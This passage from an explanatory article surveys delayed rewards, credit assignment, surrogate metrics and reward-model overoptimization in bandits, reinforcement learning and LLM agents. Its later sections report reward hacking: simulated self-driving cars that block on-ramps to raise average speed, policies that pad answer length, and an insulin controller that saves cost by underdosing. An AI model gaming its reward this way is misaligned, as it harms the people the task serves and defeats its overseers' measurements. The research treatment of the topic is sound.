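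With a constant delay, D grows in proportion to T, so √D keeps growing as the system runs. In the example, it reaches about 1.2 million after a year. A site with a 5% click rate would receive fewer clicks than that in total, so the guarantee is worthless by then. With random rewards, the loss from the delay would have stopped growing at 840 clicks.

The algorithm in the 2025 paper works without being told in advance whether rewards are steady or adversarial. It starts by treating them as steady, showing all candidates equally often and dropping any that fall clearly behind. It still shows dropped candidates occasionally, halving the frequency while a candidate stays poor and doubling it if the candidate seems to have improved. After enough signs of improvement, it switches to an algorithm built for adversarial rewards. A late result may come from a period when the candidate was shown at a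 different frequency, so the algorithm groups results by propensity, the probability of showing the candidate at the time.

Real news traffic probably lies between the extremes. MSN's policies became outdated within two days, and a reward that arrives after a week would be for stories that few people still read. Neither formula captures this loss, because both compare the learner with one fixed choice, which also becomes outdated.

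### Late results from whole episodes

In tasks with a sequence of steps, the whole record of an attempt, called an episode, can arrive late. A patient may follow a treatment and return to the clinic weeks later, or a wearable device may send its data to another machine for training. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2023) analyses such cases. The queue method does not work here, because the learner does not yet know which states the missing episodes visited and so can't sort them into queues.

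They tried two simple rules instead. Under "active" updating, the learner recomputes its policy whenever new data arrives. Under "lazy" updating, it waits until the data for some combination of state, action and step has grown by a set fraction (for example, doubled). For most of the algorithms they studied, the delay again only adds a term to the regret. That term grows with the average delay and does not depend on the number of episodes.

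That term can still be very large. For lazy updating it is roughly H² × S × A × average delay, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A task with 30 steps, 30 states and two actions multiplies the average delay by 54,000. If the learner sees the states immediately and only the rewards are late, the factor falls to H × S × A, or 1,800 in this example, because average rewards are easier to learn than how actions lead from one state to another. Howson and colleagues proved this smaller factor for one algorithm and expect it to hold more widely.

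They also ran simulations on a chain of up to 30 states, in which only the last state gives a reward and the agent must keep heading right to reach it. The loss from delay rose in proportion to the average delay, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best, although lazy updating has the better guarantee, and lazy updating came very close when it was set to update frequently. This is mild evidence that operators should use data as soon as it arrives.

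### One reward at the end of many steps

All these results assume that the learner eventually gets feedback on the value of each decision or each episode. If an episode has only a single final reward, the learner never gets separate feedback on the decisions within it.

Q-learning handles late rewards by passing value backwards from each state to the one before it, which takes many episodes. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a reward of 1 follows the last step, all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting. After the first episode, only the estimate for the last step has changed, to 0.1. In the second episode, the estimate for the step before it rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The estimate for the first step doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises by one ten-billionth. Later episodes increase it slowly, and even more slowly if the agent takes a different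 route each time.

*Eligibility traces* speed this up. The learner keeps a fading record of its recent steps, and a reward updates all of them at once, with earlier steps updated less. With a common setting, the update shrinks by 10% per step, so a step 10 back gets 35% of the full update and a step 50 back gets about 0.5%.

*Monte Carlo* learning waits until the end of the episode, then credits every step with the full return that followed it. A late reward therefore reaches the first step after one episode, without being relayed through the steps between. But the return also reflects everything else that happened, including luck, so the learner has to average over many episodes before the luck cancels out.

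### Spreading the reward over the steps

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed to move the reward to the steps that earned it. They train a second network, which reads an episode step by step and predicts the final return at each point. The reward for a step is then the change in the prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

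Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 for packing a shoe. After its first movement, the network predicts a 50% chance of success. The prediction rises to 80% when the robot grasps the shoe and falls to 30% when the shoe slips, and the attempt then fails. The new rewards are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.5, with a final correction of −0.3. They add up to 0, the same as the original reward for the attempt.

The correction keeps the total reward for every episode, and therefore the best policy, the same even if the network predicts badly. But a poor network slows learning and can add misleading rewards during the episode. The last state of an episode often contains everything needed to predict the return, so the network could ignore the earlier actions that led to it. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between successive steps instead of the full states.

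One test task has a single decision, at the start, when the agent picks one of two branches, one of which carries a bonus. Chance then moves it from state to state, and at the end it receives one sum that combines any bonus with the results of those chance moves. In longer episodes, more of that sum depends on luck. The table shows how many episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs. The Q-learning version used eligibility traces.

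| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

When the reward was delayed by 50 steps, RUDDER needed 3,884 episodes on average to learn the task, and Monte Carlo needed 73,243. Q-learning needed 466,531 episodes at a delay of only 40 steps. Individual runs varied widely, and the standard deviation for Monte Carlo at 50 steps was almost as large as its average.

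In these figures, Q-learning needed 2.6 times as many episodes when the delay rose from 10 to 20 steps, and 2.7 times as many again when it rose from 20 to 40. That growth is steeper than proportional but far from exponential, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning as exponential in the delay. More notably, the number of episodes RUDDER needed hardly changed.

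The researchers designed each of their small tasks to expose the weakness of a rival method. In another, with a 20-step delay, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes and Q-learning about 187,000. They left Monte Carlo out of that comparison, noting that it would solve the task very quickly. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER's advantage was much smaller. It learned faster than the standard method in 32 games and slower in 20, and its final score was higher in 29 and lower in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

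Some tasks tolerate late rewards without any such help. In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed every reward by a fixed number of steps, up to 100, in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body walk. The agents still received a reward at every step, but it was for an earlier action. With two learning algorithms, performance generally fell significantly only when the delay reached 100 steps. The exception was humanoid walking, which got worse quickly as the delay grew.

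They suggest that a learner can still trace a late reward to its action in simple tasks, but that the link is less obvious in a body with 21 controls. Repetition may also help, because a steady walker does much the same thing now as it did 50 steps ago, so a reward attached to the wrong step is often still roughly right. The same agents coped less well when their observations or actions were late. Acting on old information makes a controller's choices worse immediately, whereas late rewards only worsen the data it learns from.

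### One score for a whole conversation

The training of language models as agents, which came after those experiments, has renewed interest in credit assignment. An agent that repairs software reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, but it receives only one reward, when the final tests pass or fail. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment from January 2024 to July 2026. A model that answers a mathematics question writes from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens before its reward. An agent typically takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model response and a reply from its environment. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

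GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a 64-turn repair succeeds where three others fail, each of its tokens receives +1.73, including those from turns spent on the wrong file, and each token in the failed attempts receives −0.58. When one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes a failure, the dozens of sensible turns after it therefore receive the same penalty as the mistake.

This is the same problem that Monte Carlo methods have. Useful actions occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over enough attempts their average credit rises above that of useless actions. But each attempt here takes 64 calls to a large model, so running enough of them may be too expensive for anyone.

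Researchers have tried several ways to give each turn its own credit. Process reward models score every step, but they depend on costly human labels and can be noisy. GiGPO finds states that several attempts share and compares what the agent did in them. A separate approach replaces the slow reward with a faster measurement, which has its own risks. Hindsight methods work from the outcome the agent already has.

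Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, score each action by how likely it looks once the outcome is known. After a successful attempt, they add the outcome to the model's prompt and have the same model compute the probability of each action it took. They average over the tokens in each action, so that long actions are not at a disadvantage, and divide the result by the mean for the whole attempt. If three actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the mean is 0.4 and the ratios are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. They limit extreme ratios and multiply each ratio by the final return, discounted for the number of steps that remained. They then compare the results across the group of attempts and add a fraction of that comparison to the usual GRPO advantage.

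The method's main practical attraction is that it doesn't require training a second model. Tan and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its success rate was 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the rates were 91.4% and 77.6%. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions raised the method's ALFWorld rate to 96.9%.

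These large gains came on short tasks. Researchers usually stop an agent on these two benchmarks after a few dozen actions at most, and one action is often a click or a short command. A 131,000-token software repair is a much harder test of whether a model can pick out the decisive turn.

The formulas also have limits that would matter more in longer tasks. If a failed attempt earns 0, multiplying by the return gives 0 for every action in it. The method then can't separate the wrong call at turn 3 from the sound work that followed, which was the example that made GRPO look crude. In successful attempts, Tan and colleagues remove any negative correction as a precaution, so wasted turns keep their full GRPO credit while decisive turns get extra.

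Dividing by the attempt's mean causes a further difficulty. The original theory of hindsight credit divides an action's probability given the outcome by its probability when the outcome is unknown. An action that was certain either way would get a ratio of exactly 1. Tan and colleagues substitute the mean because they consider the proper denominator impractical to compute for free text. As a result, a routine action that is easy to predict can score above average even if it made no difference. The benchmark gains suggest the approximation is good enough for short tasks, but they do not show that the ratios identify causes.

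Zhang explains what it would take to identify how much credit a turn deserves for the final reward. An experimenter would return the environment and the agent to their exact state before the turn, let one copy take the original action and another take an alternative, and continue both in the same way to the end. The average difference in reward over many repeats is the credit for that turn, relative to that alternative and that way of continuing. Scores from judges, critics or probability ratios are only predictions of this difference until someone checks them against such an experiment.

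It may be impossible to tell from logs alone whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B, its choice happens to depend on a server setting that the log omits, and every task succeeds. It could be that A always works and B would have failed in the half of cases where the agent chose A, or that B always works and A would have failed in the other half. The log would be identical either way, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't reveal which tool is more reliable.

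The experiment is hard to run because feeding the same text back into a model does not restore its exact internal state, or the files and web pages the agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance. A developer can copy a software sandbox before turn 3 and try a different tool call, but cannot return a customer to the mood they were in before the agent's third message.

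## Using early signals in place of slow outcomes

A company can avoid the wait by training on something it can measure sooner. Spotify, for example, judges a podcast recommendation by how many of the next 60 days the listener plays the show. A system that waits for that number has no results for any show released in the past two months. It could instead check whether the listener returns the next day. Results would then arrive within two days, but listeners who return the next day may not keep playing the show.

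Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a *surrogate*. It is a proxy reward chosen because it is available sooner. The slow outcome is usually a proxy too. For example, 60 days of listening to a show doesn't prove that the listener is glad to have found it, and Spotify couldn't settle that by waiting longer.

### When a surrogate is valid

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. Past records contain the early measurements and the final outcome, but not who received the change under test. A new experiment contains the change and the early measurements, but its final outcome is still far off. The *surrogate index* is the average final outcome Y among people in the past records with the same early measurements S and the same background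 X:

index(S, X) = average of Y given S and X, in the past records

estimated long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it

Suppose a news publisher wants to know how a new headline policy will affect subscription renewals next year. In its past records, the renewal rate is 2 percentage points higher for each extra visit a reader makes in the first month. If a randomized test shows that the policy adds an average of half a visit per reader in that month, the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 1 percentage point.

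This prediction is right on average if three conditions hold. The experiment must assign the change at random, or as good as at random among people with the same background. The relationship in the past records must also hold for the people in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The remaining condition is *surrogacy*:

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Here W is whether a person received the change, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition means that, given a reader's background and first-month visits, knowing which headline policy the reader saw would not improve the site's forecast of renewal. It fails if clickbait brings readers back for a month but leaves them annoyed, because they would then be less likely to renew than similar readers who made the same number of visits but saw other headlines.

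The site can't test surrogacy or comparability with these data, because neither set contains both the change and the final outcome. Using several early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. For instance, a clickbait advert raises clicks without raising interest, so adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. People with more free time may both use a service more and keep their subscriptions longer, so the past records would exaggerate how much an extra visit prolongs a subscription. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this leads to overestimates even when the early measurements capture everything the change does.

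Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Nine years of records from one site, Riverside, showed that the programme had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They then estimated the effect without those outcomes, using an index built from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Averaging the employment effect over the same six quarters gave 11.7, which was too high because the effect later faded. An index built on only one quarter gave 1.1, which was far too low.

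A policy can also learn from such an index. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on an index of 18-month revenue improved on the status quo, while one trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement.

The link between early and late results can differ between groups of users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, predicted seven-day results from one-day signals at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. About 40% of its users belonged to groups that were high on short-term measures and low on long-term ones, or the reverse, so the predictor learned adjustments for each group. The researchers used its predictions to train a language model that edits the instructions for tuning the advertising system. Under one training method, a measure of advertising revenue rose by 0.76% after one day but fell by 0.91% after seven,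 while under their own method, with the same predictor, it rose by 0.96% after seven days. Predicting the long-term reward therefore did not by itself prevent a short-lived gain.

### Impatient bandits

A surrogate index makes one forecast from a fixed set of early measurements. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, revise the forecast every day until the full outcome has arrived. They worked on Spotify's podcast problem. Each listener who discovers a podcast produces a trace of 60 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every day on which they play it, and the reward is the sum. Their algorithm has three steps:

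1. From the complete traces of older podcasts, it estimates what an average trace looks like, how much podcasts differ, and how strongly the early days predict the later ones. These estimates form its starting belief about any new podcast.
2. Each day it updates that belief with whatever parts of the traces have arrived. A listener who discovered the show ten days ago contributes about ten days of data. This step is a *Bayesian filter*, and it produces a best guess of the podcast's average trace together with a measure of uncertainty.
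3. To make a recommendation, it draws one plausible average trace at random from its belief about each podcast, adds up the days, and recommends the podcast with the highest total. This method is called Thompson sampling. A podcast with an uncertain forecast sometimes gets a high draw, so the system keeps trying it until the data settle the matter.

How much this helps depends on how well the early days predict the total. The researchers measure this with the *value of progressive feedback* (VoPF), the amount of information that the incomplete traces add about a podcast's average reward, beyond what the complete ones already provide. In their model, where all outcomes follow bell curves, it is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the uncertainty without the incomplete traces, divided by the uncertainty with them (both as standard deviations). Apart from a small rounding term, their bound on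 the regret from one day's recommendations is

regret ≤ e^(−VoPF) × (bound for an algorithm that waits for complete rewards)

If the incomplete traces reduce the uncertainty about a podcast's 60-day total from 4 days to 1 day, VoPF is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the bound falls to a quarter. If they add no information, VoPF is 0 and the bound is the same as for waiting.

In simulations with traces from 200 real podcasts, the algorithm did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that received every reward immediately. A bandit that learned only from next-day returns kept losing reward. However, when the researchers replaced the starting belief with an uninformative one, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days. So most of the benefit came from the history of older podcasts, and the method relies on new podcasts behaving like them.

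Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a homepage shelf of podcasts that were new to the user. Both versions ranked podcasts by the predicted chance that the user would try the show, multiplied by the predicted number of active days if they did. The control version estimated active days only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer podcasts a fixed default, while the treatment version used the filter. For recent releases, the treatment version raised discoveries per recommendation seen by nearly 30% and active days over the next 60 days by more than 50%. Across the whole shelf, it raised active days by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly.

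These are large gains for a recommender, and Zhang and colleagues report that Spotify adopted the method. But the version tested live ranked podcasts by its best estimate, without the random draws, so the test supports the filter rather than the full bandit. The control version also had no individual forecasts for new podcasts, which made it easy to beat on recent releases.

### How a good predictor can pick the worst action

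An early signal can predict the outcome well and still lead a bandit to the wrong action. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because irregular heartbeats were associated with cardiac death. In later trials, people who took it had a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

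Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack created the paradox in simulated data. They gave five messages true conversion rates ranging from 10% to 30%. Each user's proxy was 1 for a conversion and 0 otherwise, plus random noise and a boost that depended on the message. The worst message got the largest boost. The correlation between proxy and conversion was +0.77 across users, but −1.0 across the averages for the five messages. A policy that maximized the proxy always sent the worst message, so 10% of users converted, half as many as with messages chosen at random.

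An example with invented boosts and no noise shows how both correlations can hold at once:

| Message | True conversion rate | Boost | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 25% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| E | 30% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A user who converts scores between 1.0 and 1.4 on the proxy, and a user who doesn't scores between 0 and 0.4. With equal numbers of users per message, the correlation between proxy and conversion across users is +0.94, mostly because of the wide gap between these two groups. Yet the average proxy falls from message A to message E as the conversion rate rises. A bandit can only choose the message, and the boosts outweigh the small differences in conversion rate between messages. In a real system, the boost might come from a subject line that makes everyone open the message, whether or not they want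 the service.

The paradox can also arise without any such boost. If a change greatly increases engagement among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling, total engagement can rise while retention falls.

Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox with public data on forest types. The actions were seven possible labels for a patch of forest, the outcome was whether the label was correct, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in each label. They gave rare types more weight in training, a common way to handle unbalanced data. With no extra weight, choosing the label with the highest confidence was 50% more accurate than always giving the most common label. With the heaviest weighting, it was 83% less accurate, and the correlation between proxy and outcome across labels had fallen from +1.0 to −0.82. At a middle setting, it was 27% less accurate even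 though the correlation was still +0.21. A clearly negative correlation across actions is therefore a good reason to reject a proxy, but a proxy with a positive correlation can still lead to a policy that does worse than always taking the same action.

Full reversals seem uncommon in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that a metric's own early value is often hard to beat as a surrogate for its long-run value. At Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 A/B tests.

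The exceptions cluster in areas where recommenders operate, such as content quality and pricing. Facebook, for instance, reduced the use of quality signals in ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. The evidence is also one-sided, because companies tend to stop tests that look bad early and so rarely learn how those tests would have ended. Most of these tests compare changes that people proposed, whereas a bandit searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy, so it is more likely to find actions that raise the proxy without improving the long-term outcome.

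### Five checks before launch

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for a company choosing a proxy and a policy. The checks require a log of randomly assigned messages whose final outcomes are now known.

1. Compare the messages' average proxy with their average outcome. If the rankings clearly run in opposite directions, reject the proxy.
2. Compare a policy that tailors messages to each user with two simpler ones: a single best message for everyone, and a bandit that ignores user information.
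3. Find out whether a bandit can learn the best policy from this proxy, and how fast.
4. Calculate the uncertainty of each estimate properly, because inverse propensity scoring may be too noisy to detect a small gain with any proxy.
5. Add up the delays from the proxy, the enrolment of users and the final outcome. Extra traffic makes smaller effects detectable, but a 30-day outcome still takes 30 days.

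Simulations show why averages alone can mislead in the second and third checks. In one simulation, users convert 40% of the time if the message suits their segment and 15% otherwise. With five segments of equal size and each message suited to one of them, every message averages 20%. A test of averages therefore finds no difference between messages, although matching messages to users would double conversions.

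In another simulation, user information had no value. The tailored policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, but only because some messages were better for everyone, and it had no advantage over the single best message. However, in 31% of runs, the message that looked best in the training data was not the best in the test data. A tailored policy may therefore help protect against choosing the wrong message, even when it gains nothing from personalization.

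With these checks, a company can use old data to reject a proxy that favours the wrong messages, or to find that its estimates are too uncertain to separate two policies. But a single estimate of a policy's value doesn't show how quickly a bandit would learn or how it would perform in its first weeks without rewards, and only a live test can confirm a gain. Sigerson and colleagues similarly conclude that a platform can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

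### Why a frequent reward teaches faster

Lee and colleagues simulated two proxies that favoured the same messages. One gave a signal after every decision, and the other after only 10% of them. When they trained a policy on a large log all at once, the two proxies did equally well, because a tenth of the log was enough to find the best messages.

A bandit has to choose while it is still learning. After 1,000 decisions, the frequent proxy has provided 1,000 signals and the sparse one about 100. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of signals, so estimates from the sparse proxy are about three times as uncertain. With the sparse proxy, the bandit therefore keeps sending poor messages for longer.

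Lee and colleagues measure this by replaying a log one decision at a time. The bandit picks a message for each logged user and learns from the result only if its choice matches the logged one. They repeated the comparison with public bandit software, in a simulation where random choice earned 0.641 per decision and the best policy earned 0.768. After 18,000 rounds, the bandit with the frequent proxy had learned a policy that earned 0.737, about three quarters of the way from random choice to the best policy, while the bandit with the sparse proxy had reached 0.690, about two fifths of the way. A frequent signal helps only if it favours the right actions, since otherwise the bandit learns the wrong policy sooner.

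### The evidence from Thumbtack's own messages

These results come from simulations and public datasets, and the evidence from Thumbtack's own notifications is much weaker. Same-day rewards and 30-day conversions had a correlation of about −0.8 across the five messages, and the researchers had only one split of the log into training and test periods. Of the 120 possible orderings of five messages, 8 give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would produce such a result about 7% of the time.

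In the later live test, Thumbtack used a proxy chosen with the five checks. Adding a measure of user sessions to this proxy roughly tripled the share of users who produced a signal without changing the resulting policy, which fits the argument for frequent rewards. But the test showed no overall business gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages, which performed about equally well in the group that produced most of the conversions. In the one group where the messages clearly differed, the learned policy beat random assignment by 43%, a result they label exploratory. They did not randomly assign users between a bandit trained on the chosen proxy and one trained on the simpler one-day proxy, so nobody yet knows whether the checks led to a better policy.

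## Why optimizing a proxy eventually departs from the aim

Checks like Thumbtack's can show only that a proxy tracked the outcome in past data. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well on the proxy, and the proxy may stop tracking the outcome as the policy changes. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning the result is *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains proxy reward in ways that don't help the true objective or that harm it.

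### How a good proxy goes wrong

Measurement error is the mildest cause. Suppose a publisher tests many headlines whose true click rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the test adds random error of the same size. If a headline scores 8%, its expected true rate is only 6.5%, because picking high scores favours lucky headlines as well as good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for independent, bell-shaped errors that average zero:

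expected true score = average + (measured score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the fraction drops from 1/2 to 1/5 and the expected rate to 5.6%. A higher measured score still always means a higher expected true score. Selecting on a measure with this kind of error therefore gives results that tend to fall short of the measured score, but on average they are no worse than results without selection.

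Leaving a variable out of a proxy can do real damage. Longer answers are often better because informative answers take more words, so a model that predicts human ratings may learn to reward length. A policy trained on its scores can then add words without adding information. The damage is greater when the omitted variable competes with what the proxy counts. One simulated insulin controller has a proxy reward that prioritizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. The two rewards are correlated under ordinary treatment, but a controller can always save money by giving less insulin.

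Training can also take the policy into situations where nobody checked the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy in normal traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised average speed by keeping the highway clear, while the cars on the ramps never arrived. The true score fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so nobody could have found the flaw from a log of their driving.

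(A capable policy may also manipulate the measurement itself, which a later section covers.)

### Is there a proxy that cannot mislead?

A designer might accept an incomplete proxy if improving it could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

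J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values those two rooms twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a room completely or not at all, because no plan with a higher proxy score is then worth less to the owner.

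Even that proxy fails if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic on half the days and nothing on the others scores 0.5 and has a true value of 0.5. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy score but halves the true value.

Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in any environment with finitely many states and actions, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and adjusting a stochastic policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. If neither exception applies, the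 two rewards weight the frequencies differently enough that some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

The result still holds if we restrict the policies to those within a small margin of the best proxy score, or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets allow small changes to a policy in every direction. But for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this proxy without already knowing the true reward.

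For infinite sets of policies that don't allow small changes in every direction, it is still partly unknown when a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. The researchers give one example where such a proxy exists and one where their attempt to build one fails, but no general rule. This matters in practice because a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are situations can represent only a small part of all policies, and that part may be one of the unsettled cases.

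The definition is also strict because it counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. For example, the fact that a dishwashing robot could have solved climate change instead would count against its proxy. The theorem therefore shows that almost every proxy could mislead, but not how far training can go before one does.

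### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured the distance between proxy and aim in language models in 2022. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. This "gold" model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

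To describe how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is an average over the answers that the new policy gives, in units called nats, and d is its square root:

KL = average of ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

d = √KL

If a model that used to give a certain answer 1% of the time now always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 100 = 4.6 nats and d is 2.1.

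The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is *best-of-n* selection, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 100 answers give 3.6 nats and a d of 1.9. For this method and for reinforcement learning, two curves fitted the true score, which starts at 0:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

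The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.1, and that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d:

| d | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True score, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The true score peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, while the proxy score keeps rising, so the proxy column gives no sign of the peak. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes, here 1.2 − 1.0, as the effect of selecting for error. They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

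These constants are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5. The largest real run used 60,000 answers, which gives d = 3.2. The researchers used it to test a curve they had fitted only up to 1,000 answers.

With larger proxy models, the true score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy started from a better true score and gained less than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so a given d does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

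Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove the overoptimization.

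### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments left no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

The KL part of the limit comes from how far a policy can shift probability towards good answers. The data part arises because comparisons can identify the best answer only among those they cover, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it.

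According to the formula, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats. Staying below this budget wastes information, and exceeding it risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n selection, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and took the highest true score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

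The slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. A curve in ln M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, statistically indistinguishable from the square-root form. With clean labels, the square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly looser, and ln M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The formula also levels off once K passes ln M, whereas measured true scores can fall, so it predicts the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

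### Staying close to the starting policy

The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximize: average proxy reward − β × KL

This β is a separate setting that controls the strength of the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers like those of the original model, so its scores should be most reliable for similar answers.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a developer could stop training when the true score peaks instead of using the penalty, but finding that peak requires some measurement of the true objective, because the proxy score keeps rising after it.

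Another option is to collect new human labels during training and refit the reward model. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, the reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra true score of βd ln k, where β is the curve's constant. With β = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 0.7. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds, and refitting does not reduce selection for error.

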